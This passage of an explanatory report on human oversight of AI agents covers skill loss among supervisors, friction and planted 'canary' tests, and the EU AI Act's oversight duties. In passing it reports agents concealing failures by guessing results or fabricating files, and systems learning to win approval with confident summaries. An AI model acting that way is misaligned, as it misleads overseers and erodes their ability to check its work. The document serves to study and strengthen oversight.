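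These recommendations follow sensibly from the cases, but Passi and Singh do not test them. They also do not report how often the laboratory's agents made such mistakes, so their fieldwork is more useful for learning what oversight requires than how often it fails.

### The claim that supervision erodes skill

Passi is also an author of the interview study and of the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, which draws on the interviews. The three works therefore shouldn't count as independent support for one another. The position paper makes the boldest claim, which is that supervising agents weakens the very abilities that supervision needs. The argument has four steps:

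1. People who hand work to agents practise it less, so their skills and their habit of questioning results fade.
2. They understand less of what the agents do, and approve more of it quickly or by relying on shortcuts.
3. Developers treat approvals and high ratings as signs of success when they train and evaluate systems.
4. The systems get better at winning approval, for instance with confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and careful checking becomes rarer still.

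The first two steps extend Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to AI. The other two add that poor oversight can make the system itself worse.

The best measurements of the first step come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. AI systems can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 examinations that 19 endoscopists carried out without AI, some before they began using AI routinely and some after. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

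| Endoscopists | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 study | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The figures are percentages of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth. The 2025 study counted *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer, and the Norwegian study counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres.

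The fall of six percentage points in 2025 is large enough to matter to patients. But the study compared two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload could have changed between them. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) therefore treats the fall as a signal that needs further testing rather than a demonstrated effect.

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last periods. This weakens the case for skill loss but doesn't refute it:

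- In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI helped mainly with adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres. The Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a loss among the growths for which doctors may have relied on AI most.
- AI did not raise the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may never have come to depend on it.
- The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have concealed a loss.
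- The estimates are imprecise. For the experienced group, the 95% confidence interval is consistent with a final rate of anything from about 23% to 31%.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. In their study of only six people, endoscopists who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally.

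Skill loss after using AI is therefore possible but not established, even in the field with some of the best data. Applying these findings to agents requires a further inference. An endoscopist who uses AI still guides the instrument and examines the bowel, whereas a developer who uses an agent may stop writing code almost entirely. The developer could lose more skill, but none of these studies measured this. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This finding about brain activity does not show that those people became worse at catching errors.

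The evidence for the second step is mostly self-reported. The interviews document shortcuts but don't compare them with how the same developers worked before. The decline Anthropic measured among its 1,053 testers happened within single sessions, which suggests fatigue or habit rather than lost skill.

The last two steps are inferred from separate findings. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them, and other research in which agents concealed failures by guessing results or fabricating files. These findings make the feedback loop plausible, but the paper does not identify a system in which it has occurred.

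Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine evaluate results, while people using an agent have to authorise actions within a plan that is already under way. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Adapting might be harder this time for these reasons, but the Norwegian results are a reason to take the objection seriously.

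### Reasons, pauses, rotation and practice

Some remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would be worthwhile even if skills did not fade, because people also miss errors when tired or hurried.

Before a user approves an important action, the interface might require them to answer a question such as "What evidence would change your mind?" A stronger version has them record their own decision before seeing the agent's. Psychologists call such features *cognitive forcing* because they make a person think at the moment of deciding.

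Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI system's suggestion in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In the experiment, 199 people had to replace an ingredient in a meal with one lower in carbohydrates. Some participants chose before seeing the system's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. With these designs, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought.

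This is good evidence that the order in which people see information matters. It is weaker evidence about agents, because participants made brief decisions about food and did not have to keep track of a long task. Still, the coffee-machine firm's owner could easily type the price she expects to pay for a valve before the order appears. If she remembers a price near €140, €14 will look wrong.

The time people spend answering depends on the number of requests. If a thoughtful answer takes 30 seconds, 100 requests a day take 50 minutes, while three take a minute and a half. Requiring a reason for every request would also encourage people to paste in the same sentence each time.

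**Pausing at consequential points.** The agent would stop before an important step until a person had explicitly verified it, perhaps after choosing between several options instead of accepting or refusing one. If the owner had chosen between two suppliers with both prices visible, they would have seen that one was charging a tenth as much as the other. But the system has to recognise which steps are consequential, and the purchasing service's €280 order would not have looked like one. The pause itself may do little, since experiments with forced delays in visual search have had mixed results.

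**Rotation and breaks.** Moving people between tasks, and between working with and without AI, is meant to prevent fatigue and dependence. Mitchell and colleagues cite no trial of rotation among people who supervise agents. A break can restore only the attention lost during a long session, and Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Handing over a half-finished task also takes time, and a firm with one overseer has nobody to hand it to.

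Having people regularly do the underlying work without AI would address skill loss most directly, and the lost output is easy to estimate. If an agent doubles a developer's output, working one day in ten without it reduces output over ten days by 5%, from the equivalent of 20 days' unaided work to 19. It is unknown whether one day in ten would be enough, or more than enough. The colonoscopy studies measured unaided performance after AI use but did not test practice as a remedy.

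Training people to be sceptical of AI is a cheaper alternative, but it may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model misled doctors despite their training in AI literacy.

### Planted tests

An employer that tries any of these remedies needs to know whether it works. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or for people who disagree with the agent less and less. Either pattern could also mean that the person has become more skilled or the agent more reliable.

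A planted test removes this ambiguity because the employer already knows the right answer. Mitchell and colleagues call such tests *canaries*. Airports test baggage screeners the same way. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener then finds out whether they caught it. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in effect gave each person one planted test.

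A single planted test is weak evidence of an employee's detection rate. Suppose an employee receives 100 requests a day and one in 50 is a test. After ten working days, they have faced 20 tests. If they caught 12, their estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. Ten employees would together face 200 tests in that time, and if they caught 120, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%. Planted tests can therefore measure a team of ten within two weeks, but need about 20 weeks to measure one person as precisely.

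It is less clear that planted tests keep people attentive. In principle, they should help by making dangerous requests less rare. But if one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, adding one test per 50 requests raises the share worth refusing to only about 2%. The closest experimental evidence comes from Wolfe's group, which found that bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare weapons in simulated X-rays of luggage. This supports occasional training sessions with many planted tests more than it supports scattering a few through the working day.

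Tests also cover only the errors that somebody thought to plant. A developer who catches every planted deletion command may still miss a misplaced decimal point. The system must block a planted action even if the person approves it, or the test could cause real damage.

A company can use the same method on the agent by assigning it a task that has no available answer and checking whether it reports this or makes something up. The missing price of a child's aquarium ticket would have been a good test of this kind for Magentic-UI.

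### When people switch the friction off

The main objection to slowing people down is that they won't put up with it. Many Claude Code users wrote rules to avoid its prompts, and one developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that critiquing every step an agent takes is "not scalable if I have to move fast". Companies that sell agents have little incentive to insist on features their customers dislike.

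Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, but they do not directly answer the objection that people will disable these systems or click through them. Their proposals for employers partly answer it. Employers would remove productivity targets that punish careful review, reward people for reviewing well, and give the task to someone who does not benefit when the agent's work is approved. These measures address the reason people click through, but they require staff and money. The owner of the coffee-machine firm benefits from fast orders and is also the only person who can check them.

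Passi and Singh want builders to add friction at only a few chosen points, where a user can inspect, question or stop the work before a small error grows. The evidence supports being selective. Cognitive forcing helped in an experiment with a limited set of decisions, but prompting users before every command led many of them to get rid of the prompts.

An employer can prevent staff from disabling the few remaining checks, but staff may still answer them carelessly. If staff approve dangerous requests planted as tests, adding another warning is unlikely to help. The employer could instead send them fewer requests, or show the evidence for each one, such as the last price paid beside the new price.

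## The European legal duty of human oversight

Employers have so far been largely free to decide how carefully their staff supervise AI. The European Union's AI Act will make effective human oversight a legal duty for systems that pose a significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These *high-risk* systems include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, and AI used for purposes listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers and marking exams.

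The Act divides the duty between two parties. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The *deployer*, such as an employer, uses the system. Article 14 covers what the provider must build, and Article 26 covers what the deployer must do with it.

### What the provider must build

Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This includes "appropriate human-machine interface tools". The overseer must be able to do five things:

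| What the overseer must be able to do | Example: software that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | Know that it reads scanned CVs badly, and see that nobody over 50 has reached a shortlist this month |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that people tend to accept a high score without checking |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 means "80% suitable" or "better than 80% of applicants" |
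| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Interview someone the system ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt the ranking without leaving half the applicants on an outdated list |

The second requirement is the weakest because it covers only awareness of automation bias. A provider might try to satisfy it with a warning on the screen. Awareness may not be enough to resist the bias, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained doctors in the trial that Sánchez describes. All five requirements also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so how much a provider has to do is open to argument.

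A provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. It makes sense to leave some measures to the deployer because, for example, only an employer can decide who reviews job applications and how much time the reviewers get. But instructions to the deployer cannot replace a stop control that the system lacks.

For most systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising someone in camera footage, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can do a great deal of harm.

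The two people will catch more false matches if they check separately. If each wrongly accepts 30% of false matches and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only 9%. If the second person sees the first one's verdict and usually agrees, the figure will be much closer to 30%. The EDPS recommends independent, simultaneous assessments for fast-paced, safety-critical work, and having a second person review the first decision where there is time to deliberate. Even separate checkers can miss the same things, as people and the automatic reviewer did in Anthropic's test.

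### What the deployer must do

The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must also monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months. An employer whose agent runs on another company's servers may control very few of these logs.

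Formal authority to override an algorithm can have little effect in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could override it. The EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An override button would not have solved these problems, but Article 26 would give a regulator grounds to object to them.

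IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. A chart can show who has the job, but not whether that person has the time, knowledge or permission to do it.

### Later dates and missing standards

Neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed both. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Both dates are fixed, so they will not move automatically if technical standards are late again.

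Systems already on the market before the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore buy a ranking system in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying to it. Systems for public authorities must comply even without such a change, by 2 August 2030 according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Providers of AI agents often change the underlying model, so whether the Act covers an older agent will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

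The Commission published those draft guidelines in May 2026, and the consultation ran until 23 June, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. The guidelines will not be binding, and they cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission plans further guidelines on what providers and deployers of those systems must do.

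The technical standards matter more in practice, because a company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The first harmonised standard appeared in the EU's Official Journal in autumn 2026. It covers a provider's quality management under Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), so following it creates no presumption that people can oversee the provider's product.

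A draft standard on human oversight exists. Its entry in the German catalogue, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have said that if they skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, they will address the comments in the next version. If they skip the vote on this draft, the first standard on oversight could be published with known objections unresolved.

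Company representatives dominate the committees that write these standards, according to WITNESS's *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026). WITNESS, a human rights organisation, has an interest in making this claim because it takes part in the committees and wants more groups like itself there. But the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised a related concern on 27 November, when she called for more openness about how the standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). WITNESS expects the remaining standards by early 2027, which would leave providers less than a year to apply them before the first deadline.

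### Three services from three companies

Article 14 would not have helped the owner of the coffee-machine firm with her valves. It applies only to high-risk uses, which do not include ordering parts, sending invoices or answering customers, so it would not require anyone to show her more than the three green ticks.

Suppose she now advertises for a repair technician and connects three services from three companies. One reads the CVs and fills in a table, another ranks the applicants, and a third writes to them. The CV reader records an applicant's 14 years of experience as 1.4. The ranking service correctly puts someone with 1.4 years of experience near the bottom, and the mail service sends a rejection.

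Only the ranking service is clearly high-risk. Its provider must supply an oversight interface, which could explain every score and offer an override and a stop button. The interface would still show 1.4 years. Stopping the ranking would not stop the mail service from sending rejections it had already prepared.

If the ranking company had built all three functions into its own product, it would have to provide for oversight of the whole product. The European Commission's *Article 25* would also require it to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and other help it needs. But the owner connected the services herself, and the ranking company may not know about the other two, so it has no reason to make such an agreement.

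As the deployer, the owner must ensure that any input data she controls is "relevant and sufficiently representative". The figure for an applicant's experience is relevant, but neither term clearly requires it to be correct.

The owner could also become a provider herself if she changed a system's intended purpose in a way that made it high-risk, for example by using an ordinary AI office assistant to rank job applicants. The original provider must then supply documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give her access for testing. It owes her none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. In that case, her eight-person repair firm would have to design the system's oversight without the original provider's help.

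But a disclaimer does not always protect the original provider. Under the draft guidelines, a provider that presents its system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is treated as intending them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service has no effect if the provider's marketing promotes them. Companies that sell general-purpose agents may therefore have to meet Article 14 themselves.

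Someone might also argue that the three connected services form a single AI system, because the Act defines such systems broadly. The owner might then be the provider of the combination, since she put it into service. That would make her responsible for the whole chain, although she is the person least able to change how the services work.

If the services count as separate systems, each company can comply while nobody can oversee the combined system. A regulator could object that oversight must suit the context of use and address reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a company that sells ranking software can foresee that customers will connect it to other programs. That is a good reason to require the company to show where each figure came from and to hold the results until a person releases them, but a weak reason to make it stop another company's mail service.

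There is little legal analysis of this gap. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, observes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act suggest. The Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25, and its AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms for providers and their suppliers. Useful terms would require each service to pass on the source of its data and to accept a stop command from the others.

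### Green's and Elish's objections

Some scholars doubt that such a duty helps. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are unable to do what most of them require. In his view, the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms, give a false sense of security, and let government agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

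Several cases in the EDPS briefing support him. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, an automated system compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and produced debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices but processed many without a proper check, partly because their targets rewarded volume. In Spain, an audit found that police officers followed an algorithm's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95% of cases.

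Human reviewers don't reliably remove bias either. The Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some of them received recommendations from an AI system, either one designed to reduce bias or one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

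In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which discusses Three Mile Island among other cases, Madeleine Clare Elish objects that after an accident, the nearest human operator can become a "moral crumple zone". Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the person inside, it protects the technological system at the operator's expense.

A death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how hard it can be to divide responsibility. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed her distraction but also found that Uber's system had not adequately ensured that she was supervising the car. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company. She was clearly negligent, but her job was to watch a car that rarely needed intervention, a task people do badly.

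The AI Act places the legal duty on providers and deployers, not on the employee who watches the screen, which partly answers Elish. National law may add other penalties. On 30 September 2026, 14 months before the first EU deadline, an Italian decree introduced criminal penalties for failing to adopt required human oversight of high-risk systems, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. Such penalties would strengthen oversight if prosecutors used them against managers who left the overseer without time or training, but using them against the overseer would create the crumple zone that Elish describes.

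### The case for the duty

Green's evidence is a good reason not to treat human approval as proof that a system is safe. But without a legal duty, no provider would have to build an override or a stop control, and no employer would have to give anyone the authority to use them. Knight Capital's staff could see that something was badly wrong, but they had no procedure for disconnecting the router. Article 14 would require a high-risk AI system to have an equivalent way to stop it, and Article 26 would require the deployer to suspend a system it had reason to think dangerous.

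Arthur Cox points out that, under the draft guidelines, a company cannot avoid the Act's high-risk rules by adding a person to the process, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. Oversight also doesn't replace the Act's other requirements. Article 14 treats it partly as protection against the risks that remain after a provider has met those requirements.

The EDPS accepts much of the evidence against human oversight but concludes that organisations should do it properly. Its briefing, which does not offer a legal interpretation, starts from the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues and adds practical ones:

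- Overseers need enough time for the kind of decision they face. Confirming that a photo shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence.
- They must be able to override the system without fear of punishment, even if its recommendation later proves right.
- Their training should include examples of the system failing, and guidance for decisions that have no clear right answer.
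- The interface should give them control early enough to react, and should not overload them with information.
- Outside auditors should regularly check how far staff depend on the system, as well as its technical performance.
- After a failure, investigators should ask why the alerts, tools and procedures did not help the overseer, instead of only asking why the overseer did nothing.

When staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the deployer to treat the system as if it made the decisions by itself. The deployer would then gain much less from employing someone merely to approve the recommendations.

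The briefing also presents a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux, similar to Green's. Laux would design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be mistaken or biased. Organisations would have to justify using the system, rotate the people who supervise it, let courts review the arrangements and publish the results of tests of the oversight's effectiveness. Compared with these proposals, Article 14 mainly lacks an explicit requirement to show that overseers catch errors in practice. A regulator could still demand such evidence, because the article requires that people can oversee the system "effectively".

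### Setting limits before the agent acts

Article 14 seems easiest to apply to a system that produces separate decisions, such as a score for each applicant. An agent may take dozens of small actions an hour, none of which looks important by itself. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people should therefore do more of the oversight in advance.

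Their example is the head of a research group whose agent sorts her mail, answers routine messages and arranges meetings. She writes a *normative agenda* for the agent, which contains rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which it must escalate. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's reasons for its choices, and revises the agenda. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and only reviewing overall patterns afterwards could be too late if the agent had already told a journalist about an unpublished result.

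The agenda includes values because an agent can make each immediate decision well and still fail to serve the job's purpose. Baum and colleagues mention a self-driving car that brakes, merges and gives way correctly but doesn't account for the driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. A human assistant would pick up such priorities from colleagues and conversation, but an agent needs them in an explicit form that a person can check later.

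Under this approach, the person who sets the agenda must answer for what the agent does even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. Elish's objection applies here too, since that chance does little to prevent harm if the product ignores the person's settings. Baum and colleagues partly address this by separating four kinds of failure, each of which points to a different place to look for responsibility: the person specified the wrong limits, the system translated them wrongly, the system failed to comply with them, or the later inspection missed the problem.

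The owner of the coffee-machine firm could have used a rule such as "Ask me before quoting a price more than 30% below the last one". The €17.50 price was 90% below the correct one, so the rule would have stopped both e-mails to the cafés, but she would have had to think of it beforehand.

Baum and colleagues consider their approach arguably consistent with Article 14. However, it could satisfy only part of the article, which also requires that overseers be able to override and stop a high-risk system while it is in use. Baum and colleagues agree that live intervention remains necessary, and the escalation conditions in the agenda determine when it happens.

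Their research leader has one agent and sets its agenda alone. The owner of the coffee-machine firm would have to enter her rule in several products, each with its own settings and its provider's limits. An agenda written by one person does not determine which limit applies when the limits conflict.

### Singapore's proposal for banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's banks, has taken a different approach. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, covering AI agents as well as older kinds of AI. A bank would keep an inventory of its AI uses and assess each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it. It would then match controls such as testing, monitoring and human oversight to the risk.

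The Singaporean proposal could cover uses that the EU's list leaves out. EU law treats assessing a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but it does not treat an agent that moves a bank's own money between accounts as high-risk merely because a mistake would be expensive. Under the proposal, the possible loss would itself be a reason for stricter controls. Responsibility for a chain of services would also be clearer, because the proposed guidelines address the bank that uses the services, whoever supplied them.

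The drawback is that the bank assesses its own risks. A bank that underestimates how much it relies on an agent will choose controls that are too weak. Guidelines are also less forceful than a statutory duty, although a bank has good reason to take its regulator's expectations seriously. The EU's list is cruder, but a company can't take its product off the list by rating it low-risk.

### How a regulator could test oversight

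A regulator that asks only for documents will receive job descriptions, training certificates and a log of approvals. The rate at which staff agree with the system is as poor a measure of oversight here as it was for permission prompts. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an overseer who rejects exactly those 50 and one who rejects 50 at random both agree with the system 95% of the time, as the Spanish police did.

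A better test would use planted errors, with the real interface, the usual staff and a normal day's workload. The regulator could then record where oversight fails. The figures here are invented:

| Stage | Errors remaining in the overseer's reach, out of 100 planted |
|---|---|
| The screen showed evidence of the error | 90 |
| The overseer recognised it | 54 |
| The overseer stopped it before it did harm | 36 |

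The overall result is 36%, but the results for each stage show who has to act. The provider needs to fix the ten errors that never appeared on the screen. The overseer saw another 36 errors but did not recognise them, so the provider may need to supply better evidence, or the employer may need to give more time and training. The overseer recognised 18 more but could not stop them, possibly because the control was slow or because a manager had to approve every intervention.

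The test should also count how many correct recommendations the overseer rejects, and compare the results with those of the system running alone. If the overseer's involvement makes no difference, the company should not be able to count it as a safeguard.

For connected services, the regulator would have to test the whole chain. It could change an invented applicant's experience from 14 years to 1.4 in the first service and see whether anyone stops the rejection before it is sent. Testing only the ranking service would not reveal this error. The regulator could also stop the chain during a test and count the messages that still go out, to check whether the stop control reaches every service.

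The regulator would still have to choose a pass mark, because Article 14 does not set one. Catching 36% of errors might be acceptable where errors are rare and applicants can easily have a decision reviewed, but not where a false match could lead to an arrest. If neither the provider nor the deployer can raise the figure to the pass mark, people cannot effectively oversee the system, and the provider should not be allowed to sell it for that use.
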